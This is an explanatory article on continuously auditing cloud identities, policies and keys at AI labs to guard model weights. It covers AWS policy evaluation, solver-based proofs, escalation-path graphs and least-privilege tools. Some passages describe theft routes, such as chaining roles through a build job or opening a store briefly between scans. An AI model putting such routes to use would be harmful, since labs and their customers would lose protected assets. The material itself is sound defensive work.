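# Continuous auditing of cloud permissions and credentials at AI labs

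## Cloud identities, permissions and keys at an AI lab

Continuous auditing of cloud permissions and credentials means constantly checking, mostly with software, which people and programs can reach an organisation's systems in a rented cloud, and withdrawing any access they do not need. A cloud is a set of data centres that a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft runs and rents out over the internet. AI labs keep much of their most valuable property there, above all their models' weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that, loaded into the right software, make up the model. A thief can copy the weights without entering a building, because the provider's software carries out any request that arrives with valid proof of identity and enough permission, and it often has no way to detect that the proof was stolen.

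### One request to read a file of weights

A cloud identity is any person, program or machine that the cloud can recognise and grant access to. A training job that loads weights saved by an earlier run is one example. Programs usually run under a service account, which Google Cloud's *IAM principals* defines as an account for an application or computing workload instead of an individual user. An engineer who starts a program on Google's cloud names the service account it will run as. Google also creates some service accounts to let its services act on a customer's files and machines, so a lab's full list of identities includes some that nobody at the lab made.

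The job proves its identity with a credential. A person might use a password, while a program on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, often signs each request with an access key, which consists of an identifier and a secret. Long-lived keys stay valid until someone revokes or replaces them, but short-lived tokens expire within minutes or hours.

What happens next on AWS is the work of a component named IAM, for identity and access management. As AWS's *How IAM works* describes the sequence, IAM first matches the credential to an identity that the lab's account trusts. It then collects the facts of the request: the action (read), the resource (this file), the identity, circumstances such as the network address and the time, and any labels on the resource. With those facts it picks out the policies that apply. A policy is a written rule that allows or denies named actions on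 named resources, sometimes under conditions, for example "the service account for this project may read files in this folder, from the lab's own network only". Within a single account the outcome comes down to one line of logic:

allowed = (some policy allows it) and (every ceiling in force allows it) and (no policy denies it)

Some policies, such as a limit that the lab sets for its whole organisation, grant no access themselves and only cap what other policies can grant. If any policy denies a request, the request fails even if other policies allow it. Requests that no policy mentions are also denied. The main exception is the root user, the login used to open the account, which can generally do anything in that account.

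The job often gets its permissions by temporarily assuming a role, a set of permissions available to approved identities. In Google Cloud, by contrast, a role is a bundle of permissions that an administrator grants to an identity on some resource, and the grant lasts until somebody removes it. Google arranges resources as a tree, with the organisation at the root, then folders, then projects, then the files and machines inside them, and a grant at any point covers everything beneath. An engineer who received a reading role on a folder for one week's debugging can still read weights saved in that folder a year later, even though the weights' own access policy doesn't list that engineer. To find everyone who can read a file, an auditor has to combine the file's own policy with the policies of every container above it.

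A second check applies if the lab has encrypted the file with its own key in a key management service, a cloud service that holds cryptographic keys and uses them on request without releasing them. On AWS, the storage service must confirm that the identity requesting the file also has permission to decrypt with that key. The storage service keeps an encrypted data key beside each file. According to AWS, it sends this data key to the key management service, which decrypts it with the lab's key and returns it. The storage service then decrypts the file, sends it to the job and erases the data key from memory as soon as possible.

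So the job needs two permissions, one on the file and one on the key, and a careless rule about the folder is not enough to expose the weights. The lab has to choose this protection, though. AWS has encrypted every new file automatically since January 2023, but by default it uses keys that the storage service manages, which require no separate permission. When the key does require its own permission, using it also leaves an entry in the audit log, which records which identity did what, to which resource, and when. A setting that can cut the bill for key requests by up to 99 percent does so by sending far fewer of them, which leaves fewer log entries, and those entries name the storage folder instead of the individual file.

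### What a thief gains from each kind of key

Here, "key" can mean an access key or a cryptographic key, and an audit has to track both. An access key is a credential that establishes who is making a request. A cryptographic key encrypts data, or signs it so that others can check where it came from.

A thief with a stolen credential can do whatever the identity behind it can do. If the training job's access key leaks, whoever holds it can request the weights, and the cloud will fetch and decrypt them as it would for the job, so the thief never needs to see the encryption key.

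A 2025 draft of NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* explains that someone who steals an encryption key can read everything the key has encrypted or will encrypt, and can encrypt false data that appears to come from the lab. To read the lab's data, the thief also needs the encrypted files. AWS's *How Amazon Simple Storage Service (Amazon S3) uses Amazon KMS* states that the keys protecting stored objects never leave the key management service unencrypted, which removes the most direct way to steal a master key. An attacker would then turn to the credentials of anyone with permission to use the key.

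A stolen signing key lets the thief make forged software or messages look genuine. The worst case is the theft of a signing key from a certificate authority, the body that issues digital certificates, because the thief can then create credentials for any identity they choose. NIST considers undetected theft the worst form of compromise. It advises owners to keep an inventory of their keys, destroy those they no longer need and minimize the data that losing any one key would expose. The same advice applies to credentials.

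### What a lab has to lose

Weights come first because a thief who copies them gets the result of expensive training. RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The thief can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

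Code and research results are harder to contain than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that a training method can exist at once in source code, documents, chat messages and its inventors' heads. Stolen weights give the thief one working model, whereas a stolen method can improve every later model the thief trains, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Cloud permissions control access to the code and documents, but not what researchers say in conversation at a conference.

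Labs also hold the data that customers type, upload or supply for further training, and they sell access to models whose weights stay private. A thief with a stolen customer key can use a model at the customer's expense. RAND describes a subtler attack, in which the thief uses an employee's credentials to reset the counters that cap a customer's usage, then collects enough of the model's answers to train an imitation.

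An audit of cloud access is directed against three harms.

The simplest attack is to steal a credential or cryptographic key. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that even the weakest class of attacker could exploit exposed credentials, because the defender's mistake creates the opening.

Excess permissions, those beyond what an identity's work requires, increase the damage a stolen key can do. If a training job needs to read only one folder but somebody gave it read access to all storage to save time, its stolen key exposes every model the lab has instead of just that folder. Excess permissions can also cause harm without a theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access to a lab's code might reveal restricted material to staff who are not authorized to see it.

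Someone whose access is valid and whose permissions match the job can still misuse that access. For example, a researcher who is allowed to read the weights could copy them for a competitor. Comparing permissions with duties will not reveal this. Reducing the number of people with such access, monitoring what they do, and requiring a second person's approval can help. Experts consulted for RAND's 2024 report broadly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

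### RAND's security levels

The usual yardstick for this comes from the same 2024 RAND report, which lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. One category is the compromise of existing credentials, which RAND takes to include encryption keys. It covers tricking staff into giving up credentials, guessing passwords, finding exposed credentials, and using a first foothold to obtain more. The report also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest class of attacker (OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity") that a system at each level could probably stop.

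| Level | Attacker class | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access |
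| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades |

Two features of RAND's scale matter for an audit. It covers insider threats only from SL3, so a lab can meet SL2 with no defence against its own staff. Its wording is also weaker at SL5, which describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the operations that level covers. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since renamed the 2024 scale "weight security levels" and added a parallel scale for research insights.

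### Why a yearly review falls short

Many organisations review access on a fixed date, when managers confirm that each person still needs the permissions they have. These reviews soon go out of date as staff join, leave and change teams, projects end, and engineers create service accounts for experiments that last a week. Yi (2024), in *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy*, an undergraduate thesis at Seoul National University, considers a company with about a hundred developers sharing one cloud account. Its administrator has to sort every resource by team, write policies for each team and attach them by hand, and a small change to one product can mean rewriting many of them. A large lab has more developers, resources and policies to manage.

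The cost of waiting is easy to estimate. If unneeded grants appear at a steady rate and each review removes all of them, a grant survives for half the interval between reviews on average, so the number standing at any time is about

rate of new unneeded grants × interval ÷ 2

If ten grants go stale each day, a yearly review leaves an average of about 1,800 of them open, while a daily check leaves five. Real reviews miss some stale grants, so both figures are too low, but the ratio between them depends only on how often reviews happen.

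*State of Cloud Security*, a report by the cloud monitoring vendor Datadog, found that 43% of AWS user identities had active keys created within the past year. At a lab with the same share, more than four in ten of these identities would have keys at the annual review that no earlier review could have covered. In the same data, the share of AWS users with access keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. Keys that old should have come up in at least three yearly reviews. Either nobody held the reviews or the reviewers left the keys active, but the data don't show which. If the reviewers left them active, checking more often will not help unless somebody also acts on the findings.

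### The audit loop

Continuous auditing replaces the annual date with a cycle of six steps.

1. List the identities, meaning staff, contractors, service accounts and roles, together with the credentials each one holds. Anything missing here escapes every later step.
2. Compute what each identity can do once all the policies that apply to it are combined, its effective permissions. For the training job this takes in the folder's rules, the containers above it, any ceilings, and the separate permission on the encryption key. It also means looking for escalation paths, chains of permitted steps by which an identity can gain more access than anyone gave it directly.
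3. Compare that access with need. Software can show that the job has not used a permission for three months. It cannot always show whether the permission is waste or the one that an engineer will want during a failure at night, and somebody who knows the work may have to decide.
4. Withdraw the excess, along with leaked and forgotten credentials. This is not instant even when automatic: Google Cloud warns that a change to permissions can take time to affect its access checks.
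5. Watch how identities use what they keep. For a researcher who copies weights that they have every right to read, this is the step most likely to raise an alarm.
6. Test the result, for instance by trying to read the weights from an identity that should fail, and by checking that the attempt shows up in the log.

The steps run at different speeds. Software can repeat the listing and the computation whenever a policy changes, but judging whether a permission is needed requires a long enough record of activity, and a serious test may take a team several weeks. Speed matters more for some assets than for others. The weights of a large model run to terabytes, so copying them takes time and an alert may arrive before the copying ends. A training method can fit in a few lines of code, in which case only the steps that come before the theft help.

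## Working out what each identity can really do

To find out whether an evaluation job can delete a model's weights, an auditor needs the effective permissions of the job's role, which depend on every policy that affects the role. On a large cloud, reading only the policy attached to the role can be misleading. That policy may grant a deletion that a limit set elsewhere blocks, and the job may have access to files that the policy doesn't list.

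### How a cloud combines its policies

Most of the published analysis deals with AWS, where several kinds of rule can bear on one request. Each kind picks out a set of requests, a request being one action on one resource in particular circumstances:

- *I*: grants from identity policies, which an administrator attaches to a user or role.
- *R*: grants from resource policies, which sit on the resource itself (a storage folder, say) and name the roles that may use it.
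- *N*: grants from resource policies that name one particular user, or one particular session of a role, instead of the role as a whole.
- *B*: the permission boundary, a ceiling on a single user or role.
- *S*: the session limit, a ceiling that a program can set when it takes on a role for a time.
- *O*: organisation-wide limits, ceilings that apply across the lab's accounts.
- *D*: everything that any of these policies explicitly denies.

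For a request within one account, the effective permissions *E* are then

E = ( O ∩ ( ( (I ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ S ) ∪ N ) ) \ D

Here ∪ combines two sets, ∩ keeps only what both contain, and "\ D" removes everything in *D*. An unset ceiling counts as containing everything.

The formula summarises the sequence of checks that AWS (2025) publishes. The cloud first searches all applicable policies for an explicit denial and refuses the request if it finds one. It then checks the organisation-wide limits, the resource policies, the identity policies, the boundary and the session limit, in that order.

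Take an invented evaluation job whose role has a boundary and no session limit.

| Request | Who grants it | Do the ceilings allow it? | Explicit denial? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the weights | Role's own policy | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Delete the weights | Role's own policy | No, the boundary omits it | No | Refused |
| Read customer logs | Role's own policy | Yes | Yes, on the log folder | Refused |
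| Read another team's test results | That team's folder policy | Yes | No | Allowed |

An auditor who read only the role's own policy would list three permissions, two of which do not work, and would miss the role's access to the other team's results.

The set *N* sits outside the boundary and the session limit because of the order of the checks. If a folder's policy names a particular user, the cloud can allow the request before checking that user's boundary. The rule that every ceiling in force must allow a request therefore has an exception. Suppose a lab uses boundaries to limit what its contractors' user identities can do. A researcher who names a contractor in a folder's policy gives that contractor access to the folder, even if the boundary omits it. An organisation-wide limit or an explicit denial would still stop the contractor.

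For most resources, a grant in either the identity policy or the resource policy is enough, but an encryption key's own policy must allow its use, and a role's trust policy (the resource policy that lists who may take on the role) must allow the identity to take it on. For weights that a lab has encrypted with its own key, the auditor has to work out *E* twice, once for reading the file and once for decrypting with the key.

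Requests from one account to another are even harder to assess, and a lab is likely to have many of them. Yi recommends giving each team its own account and keeping large files such as model parameters in one place for the other accounts to read, since copying them is expensive. According to AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*, such a request is evaluated once in each account and succeeds only if both evaluations result in "allow".

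*Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni et al., 2025), a paper by Amazon engineers, uses a small example to show why an auditor cannot check the two policies separately and combine the answers. In the example, a role called Ace in account 111 tries to read a file from a store called Photo in account 222.

- If Photo's policy allows account 111, but Ace has no policy of its own, the cloud refuses.
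- If Ace's policy allows the read, but Photo has no policy, the cloud refuses.
- If Ace's policy allows the read and Photo's policy allows account 111, the cloud allows it.

Checked alone with Ace as the requester, Photo's policy gives a "no" even in the last case, because it names the account and never mentions Ace. The cloud's answer is "yes" because Photo's owner has trusted account 111 as a whole, and the administrator there has passed that trust on to Ace. A correct analysis has to evaluate Photo's policy twice, once for Ace and once for the account:

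allowed = (Ace's policy allows it) and (Photo's policy allows Ace, or allows Ace's account), provided nothing denies it

If a weights store's policy grants access to a whole account, whoever runs that account decides who can read the weights. The list of readers can then grow without any change to the store's policy.

### Proving that no outsider can reach a resource

An auditor could test access by trying requests, but the possible requests are practically endless, since names, files, addresses and times can all vary. A better way is to turn the policies into a logical formula and give it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true and can also establish that there are none. Amazon's tool for this is Zelkova, which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, described in 2018. (SMT, for satisfiability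 modulo theories, is the family of solvers it uses.)

Their worked example is a university course with an exam and an answer sheet. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both files. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. For read requests, the formulas are

X = (student and exam) or (assistant and (exam or answers))

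Y = (any file in the folder) and not (student and answers)

To compare them, the solver looks for a request that makes X true and Y false. None exists, which proves that Y allows everything X allows. Many requests make Y true and X false, including one in which a stranger reads the answer sheet. Whoever wrote Y wanted to keep the answers from students, but Y lets everyone else on the internet read them, presumably including any student who logs out first.

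A lab can use the same comparison on its weights:

1. Translate the store's policy into a formula.
2. Write the intended limit as another policy, for example "only identities in our organisation may read this store", and translate that too.
3. Have the solver search for a request that the store's policy allows and the limit does not.
4. If it finds one, the store is open to somebody it should exclude. If it establishes that there is none, the limit holds for every possible request under that policy, including those that no tester would have thought to try.

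Zelkova can also return "unknown" when its solvers run out of time or a policy contains something it cannot handle. No known method is fast in every case when policies contain wildcards, the symbols that stand for any run of characters, though Zelkova answered 99% of one million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. An audit should treat an "unknown" as a finding and send it to a person.

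Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, and the Ace example shows why that is not enough. Barnett and colleagues used it to build a model of the whole decision, with separate calls to Zelkova for the role and for the account. They tested the model against AWS's real engine on about 1,500 cases, covering combinations of policy types and of policies that allow, deny or don't address a request, and the two agreed on every case. Another version, written from AWS's public documentation, got two edge cases wrong, and AWS has since changed the documentation. These results are good evidence that the model is right and that a careful customer relying on the documentation could have been mistaken. Outsiders cannot repeat the test in full because the engine's code is closed. Amazon uses the model internally to list every identity that can reach sensitive customer data, and labs have almost the same question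 about their weights. On a sample of a million queries, the median answer took 182 milliseconds.

Customers mostly use this technology through IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS service that reports who can reach a resource. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that the service runs Zelkova on a policy repeatedly, with increasingly specific queries, to describe the kinds of access the policy allows. It reports access that a policy permits even if nobody has used it. If it cannot determine whether a statement lets an outsider in, it reports a finding anyway, which suits a store of model weights because a false alarm does less harm than a missed exposure.

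The strength of such a proof depends on what counts as an outsider. Access Analyzer looks for access from outside a "zone of trust", which AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* defines as the account or organisation that the customer chose during setup. It treats sharing inside the zone as safe. If a lab chooses its whole organisation, a contractor team with an account there could gain read access to the weights and the external analysis would report nothing. RAND's scale expects protection against insiders from SL3 upwards, so a lab aiming that high needs the companion feature that AWS (2025) added that June, which lists the users and roles inside the organisation that can reach chosen resources. This feature produces no findings for an organisation with more than 70,000 users and roles. It can also overstate access. According to AWS's *InternalAccessDetails*, the analysis may leave out an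 organisation-wide limit even when the finding records that the limit exists.

Whether a policy is "public" also depends on the definition. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of Zelkova's tests for a public policy is whether it admits more than a set number of internet addresses. A policy that admits fewer is not public by that test, even if one of the addresses belongs to a competitor.

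*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a conference talk, argues that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary here, even though its speakers followed the Zelkova paper to write a simplified policy parser that uses an existing kind of solver to compare how much policies allow. The exam example somewhat supports their view, since a crude scan for "everybody" in a policy would have caught the mistake. But Backes and colleagues also describe a case that such a scan could miss. Two policies on a message queue each restrict senders to a single named source, and they differ only in a prefix on the condition. With the prefix, the condition also holds when a request names no source, so anyone can send messages by leaving the field blank. A scan that only checks whether a condition is present would pass both policies, while Zelkova marks only the one with the prefix as open to the world. Someone could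 add a rule for that prefix to the scanner, but only after learning about the problem. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a solver-based check that Stedi, a software company, built for the narrower purpose of proving that its own staff cannot reach customer data, which a lab might also like to be able to prove.

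### Following access from one identity to the next

The weights can be exposed even if a solver is right about every request. Suppose a lab gives each of its 40 researchers a notebook (an online page for writing and running code) with its own role.

- The notebook's role can start build jobs, which assemble software, and can read what they produce. It has no permission on the weights store.
- The build job's role can read source code and write finished software. It can also read the weights store, because somebody once needed a build that packaged a model for release.
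- The weights store's policy lists the training job and the build job.

The notebook's role can get the weights through the build job, even though no policy grants it that access. The researcher decides what code the build job runs, and that code runs with the build job's permissions. A build can therefore copy the weights into its output, where the notebook can read them. The solver's result that the role can't read the weights is correct only for direct requests.

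To find such a chain, software draws a graph. Every identity and every sensitive resource becomes a point. An arrow runs from one identity to another if the former can act with the latter's permissions, and from an identity to a resource if it can read it. Here the path is

notebook → build job → weights store

The search begins with the notebook alone, adds every identity it can start or take on, then everything those identities can start or take on, and stops when a round adds nothing new. What the notebook can reach is everything that the members of the collection can do between them:

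Reach(notebook) = E(notebook) ∪ E(build job)

Every arrow depends on effective permissions, so the two methods work best together, with the solver determining which arrows exist and the search linking them into paths. An arrow can depend on more than one policy. For example, Alibaba Cloud lets a caller take on a role only if the caller's policy allows it and the role's trust policy accepts the caller.

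Cutting either arrow breaks the chain, but the cost is very different.

| Arrow removed | Paths closed | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| One notebook → build job | 1 of 40 | That researcher can no longer start builds |
| Build job → weights store | 40 of 40 | Builds that package weights for release |

The lab should remove the build job's access to the weights store. If it still needs to package weights for release, it can create a separate role for that work that no notebook can use. Then it should run the search again, because the notebooks may have another route to the weights.

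The graph's arrows are fixed, but some permissions let an identity edit policies and so create new arrows. *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) handles this with model checking, a technique for finding rare faults in hardware and software. Each state in the model consists of the organisation's identities, resources and policies, along with the credentials an attacker holds. Each permitted action leads to a new state, perhaps with a changed policy or an extra credential. A solver looks for a single action that reaches the target, then a sequence of two, then three, up to a chosen length. Tracking the whole state also handles cases where an attacker gives up some permissions to gain others, which the simple search gets wrong because reach does not always grow with each step.

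The model pessimistically assumes that the attacker already holds one working credential, knows what resources exist, and writes the most permissive policy possible whenever they can write one. The model also ignores network barriers such as firewalls.

Shevrin and Margalit tried it on a large financial institution's pre-production cloud, which had about 100 accounts with around 300 identity-related resources in each. The security team ran 141 queries, most of them about who could read or write particular stores and message queues. Ninety-nine queries returned at least one path, and 42 returned none within ten steps. About 60% of the paths had one step, and some of these were intended access. Only two paths had as many as five steps. The researchers estimated that roughly half of the findings needed fixing, and changing one policy was usually enough to close most of the paths to a given target,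 as in the notebook example. In one case, somebody had copied a policy from another account without changing the account number in it, so a statement meant to deny certain actions to a role denied them to a role of the same name in the other account.

The tool was fast enough for a nightly audit. On a laptop, it found planted paths of up to five steps in single accounts in under 40 seconds, and a two-step path across 80 accounts in about six and a half minutes. A search that finds nothing does not prove that no path exists, because Shevrin and Margalit left out the part of the algorithm that can prove this. They also describe their model as neither complete nor free of false alarms. It covers only the ways of gaining access that they wrote into it, so the tool would miss a path that depends on any other. However, they report that in the trial, the targets of the 42 queries that found nothing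 were in fact unreachable.

Nguyen, Ho and To (2025) argue in *SkyEye* that most existing tools miss chains of this sort. They say that static tools, which inspect written policies without running anything, flag isolated mistakes such as an overly generous policy but overlook the steps that link one identity to another. They add that tools that work from a stolen or borrowed credential usually use one credential at a time, which limits what they can find because viewing policies itself requires permission. In the notebook example, the notebook's credential might be able to list its own policies but not those of the build job, so a tool using that credential alone would never find the arrow to the weights. SkyEye combines what several credentials can view and follows the roles that each can take on in turn.

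The complaint about single credentials is sound for penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's consent and start with whatever access they can get. It applies less to a lab's own auditors, who can give their software permission to read every policy in the organisation. The complaint about static tools is too broad, because Shevrin and Margalit found chains of up to five steps using only an exported copy of the policies. The static tools that fail are those that check policies one at a time, as many scanners do. SkyEye also covers only AWS.

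### What the analysis leaves out

Many organisations use more than one cloud, each with its own permission rules. Google passes grants down a tree of folders and projects. Microsoft's Azure pairs each role with a scope, the level of the hierarchy at which it applies. A formula that is right for AWS will give wrong answers for either, so each cloud needs its own translation before anyone can join the graphs. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) proposes a common form in which a single link, labelled with the permitted operations, connects a group of users, a group of resources and the rules that govern them. Paths that cross between clouds are harder to trace. If a program in one cloud can obtain a token that another cloud accepts, each provider's tool covers only its own part of the path. Access Analyzer, for example, has no data on the users or policies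 inside an outside account, partly to protect that customer's privacy.

Cloud policies also don't cover the permissions inside an application. For example, an internal website where staff chat with unreleased models might run under one service account that can read all the weights, while the site's own settings determine which employee can use which model. The cloud checks only the service account, so the graph shows a single arrow from the site to the weights and omits the perhaps 300 people who use the site. Some developers write such rules in Cedar, an open-source language from AWS for an application's own permissions, and an auditor could convert those rules into arrows. Where that isn't possible, the safe assumption is that anyone who can log in to the site can do whatever the site can do. This will be too pessimistic for a well-built site, but the policies alone cannot show which sites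 are well built.

Results also go out of date, because policies change quickly after an analysis runs. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) followed one large Azure customer for about a year. The customer began with some 11,000 program identities holding permissions, and about 20,000 more appeared or reappeared during the year, or roughly 55 a day. Of those that Parisel could observe for long enough, 99.2% ended up with a set of permissions that already existed at the start of the year, nearly always from their first appearance. An audit can therefore analyse each distinct set of permissions once. But Parisel's grouping records the level at which a role applies and not the particular resource, so a program that can read the weights project may fall into the same group as one that can read an unimportant project. For the most valuable stores, the audit still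 has to check each identity separately.

Parisel also found 132 program identities, in a group of about 1,200, whose permissions kept passing through the same cycle of states, with at least one step that had no direct way back. A program that can only read on the day of the audit may have an owner's rights at another point in its cycle, so Parisel would score it by the state with the most access. The evidence comes from one customer, and Parisel did not test whether any of these cycles had led to a security incident.

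Results can go stale even if the lab changes nothing, because cloud providers update the ready-made policies that customers attach to their roles. In December 2021, AWS accidentally added permission to read stored files to a policy for its support service that was supposed to cover only the files' metadata (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026, *Permissions on the Loose*).

Rescanning shortens the delay but doesn't eliminate it. Access Analyzer can take up to 30 minutes to update a finding about external access after a policy changes, and up to a day for a change to an organisation-wide limit on resources. AWS says that in rare cases Access Analyzer isn't notified of a change, which delays the finding. For internal access, AWS runs a daily check of the resources the customer has selected. Someone could open a data store for ten minutes, copy a training method and close the store again between two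 scans.

A lab can avoid the delay by analysing a proposed policy before it takes effect. Barnett and colleagues describe an Amazon tool that does this for organisation-wide limits. It checks that the new version would neither permit access that should never exist nor block access that a working application needs. Such a check covers only the changes that pass through it. If an engineer edits a policy by hand during an outage, the lab won't find out what the edit allowed until the next scan.

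## Finding and removing permissions that are not needed

Once an auditor has worked out what an identity can do, the next job is to decide how much of it the identity needs. The excess permissions are the difference:

excess = granted \ required

The policies determine which permissions are granted, as the previous section explained. Nobody writes down which permissions are required, so the auditor has to estimate them, and most of the difficulty is in making that estimate.

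Studies usually measure the excess in one of two ways:

ratio = number granted ÷ number required

removable share = (number granted − number required) ÷ number granted

Yeboah-Duako and Datta give the example of an open-source task-management app on AWS. Its five functions, small programs that the cloud starts on request and stops when they finish, create, list, fetch, update and delete tasks in one database table. The developer wrote a single policy with six permissions for all five functions, which makes 30 grants. Each function calls the database in only one way, so the app needs only five grants. It has six times as many as it needs, and 25 of the 30 (83.3%) can be removed.

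One of the six permissions is not used by any function, but deleting it everywhere would remove only 5 of the 30 grants. Removing the other 20 unneeded grants requires giving each function its own policy. At present, an attacker who takes over the listing function through a malicious software library can delete every task. If that function had its own policy, the attacker could only read them.

Both measures count actions but not the resources those actions apply to. A training job whose only permission is to read files would score a perfect ratio of 1 even if it could read every model the lab has. This is a large omission, because 354 of the 789 apps that Yeboah-Duako and Datta analysed had a policy that applied to all resources. The measures also give deleting a model the same weight as reading a label. For its most valuable stores, a lab would do better to list who can reach them and ask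 whether each one needs access.

### Three ways to estimate what an identity needs

The easiest evidence to collect is the date on which an identity last used a permission. AWS shows recent activity within four hours and keeps dates for whole services for at least 400 days. According to AWS's *View last accessed information for IAM*, dates for individual actions began later, in April 2020 for file storage, April 2021 for virtual machines, functions and IAM itself, and May 2023 for everything else. In an example on AWS's security blog, an administrator sees that a payment app's role has not used its permissions to create data stores or change their policies for 30 days, and removes those permissions. The check takes minutes, but AWS records the dates by service or action, not by file, so an auditor can learn that a training job reads storage but not which models it reads.

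Audit logs are more detailed, and software can turn them into a policy. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a service that goes through up to 90 days of a role's log and drafts a policy from the actions it finds. Its gaps matter to a lab:

- It does not identify individual actions on stored data. For a job that only reads weights, it can report that the job used storage, but somebody has to add the read permission by hand.
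- It omits the permission to hand a role to another program, because AWS's log does not track it. Attackers use that permission to build escalation paths.
- It includes requests that the cloud refused, so an intruder's failed attempt could end up in the draft as a permission to grant.

D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, take a different route and narrow the policy a role already has. Their tool, built at AWS, works in three steps:

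1. Match each request in the log to the first statement in the policy that allows it.
2. For each part of that statement (the action, the resource, the network address), find the narrowest pattern that covers every matched request.
3. Drop any statement that no request matched.

Suppose a statement lets a job perform any action beginning with "Get" on everything under "weights/", but the log shows that the job has read only "weights/run7/config" and "weights/run7/shard1". The replacement statement allows only reads under "weights/run7/". The job can still read shard 2, which it has not yet read. A policy that listed only the logged requests would be tighter, but it would block the job the first time it tried to read a new file.

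D'Antoni and colleagues tried this on 11 working roles that others at Amazon volunteered, with three months of logs for each. The tool removed 76% of the permitted actions on average, ranging from 50% to 99% per role, and cut the largest role from 726 actions to 20. To check whether the new policies were too tight, the researchers built them from the first part of each log and tested them against the whole log. Policies built from the first half allowed every request, but one built from the first tenth allowed only 62%, because the early part of some logs dealt with resources that the role later deleted or replaced. The test can't detect permissions that a role needs but didn't use in those three months. The method also assumes that the log contains no malicious requests, since it would preserve an intruder's access along with the owner's.

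RESTRICTER, a newer tool, applies the same idea to policies written in Cedar. It tightens each rule in turn, using a log of allowed and denied requests (*Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with RESTRICTER*, 2026). A lab could use such a tool on the internal website where staff chat with unreleased models.

Code analysis can find permissions that a program may need but has not yet used, because the source code includes calls the program has not yet made. Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *IAM Policy Autopilot*, describe an AWS tool that finds a program's calls to AWS, looks up the permissions for each, and adds those needed for any actions the call triggers elsewhere. For instance, saving a file to an encrypted store also requires permission to use the encryption key, even if the code never mentions encryption. The tool records the line of code behind each permission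 so that a reviewer can check it.

The tool's policies were enough to run nine of ten test applications. They contained 2.2 to 4.4 times the minimum number of actions, depending on the programming language, while the best possible selection of AWS's ready-made policies contained 51 times the minimum. On a live chatbot application, 11 of 12 components worked with the tool's policies, which on average contained fewer actions than the developers' own. The twelfth failed because it fetched a setting through a helper library, and the tool recognises only direct calls. The policies also leave many resource names as wildcards, so an engineer still has to specify which store the program may read.

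Filieri and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write the chatbot's policies five times for each component. With a plain request, the policies worked every time for one of the 12 components. When the request told the model to use wildcards in resource names, they worked every time for 11. The model found the permission for the setting that the tool missed. The researchers object that a small change in wording or a second run can produce a different policy, which makes the result hard to audit.

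| Method | How far it looks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Last-used dates | 400 days or more for services on AWS | Which files the identity used |
| Policies from logs | Up to 90 days in AWS's service | Anything that did not happen in that time |
| Code analysis | Every call it can find in the source | Calls through helper libraries, and whatever people do by hand |

Filieri and colleagues suggest using code analysis to write a program's first policy, then using logs to narrow it after release. When the program is already running, a more cautious rule is to remove a permission only if it appears in neither the logs nor the code.

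### What a study of 789 applications found

Yeboah-Duako and Datta used code analysis to measure how common excess is. They collected popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and kept those that used one widely adopted framework for deploying functions. That left 789 applications for AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running functions, with 1,293 functions between them. Their tool, PrivLess, does the following:

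1. It traces the calls that each function can make to AWS, including calls in other code that the function relies on.
2. It looks up the permission for each call. No cloud provider publishes a complete list, so the researchers compiled one from six kinds of evidence, such as AWS's documentation and its naming conventions, with a weighted vote to settle conflicts.
3. It compares the result with the developer's policy and makes two corrections. It discards any permission that the developer never granted, on the assumption that the app works. It also restores some permissions that it found no call for, if the function uses the same service with the same kind of access and no other function in the app needs them.

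The second correction resolves doubtful cases in developers' favor, yet 376 applications (47.7%) still had excess permissions. The true share may be higher, because the paper's rates imply that about 75 of the 184 applications with wildcards in their permissions had no excess. That is hard to believe, since most of the 184 allow every action in at least one service.

The paper's introduction gives averages of 418.75 permissions granted and 1.55 required per application, but its results section gives 683.37 and 2.40. The introduction's figures are probably averages per function, mislabeled as per application, because the study's totals work out to about 416 permissions granted per function (538,390 ÷ 1,293). The median application had nine permissions and needed one, so neither pair of averages describes a typical application.

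| Applications | Number | Average granted | Removable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With wildcard permissions | 184 | 2,877.62 | 98.69% |
| Without | 605 | 14.72 | 61.78% |

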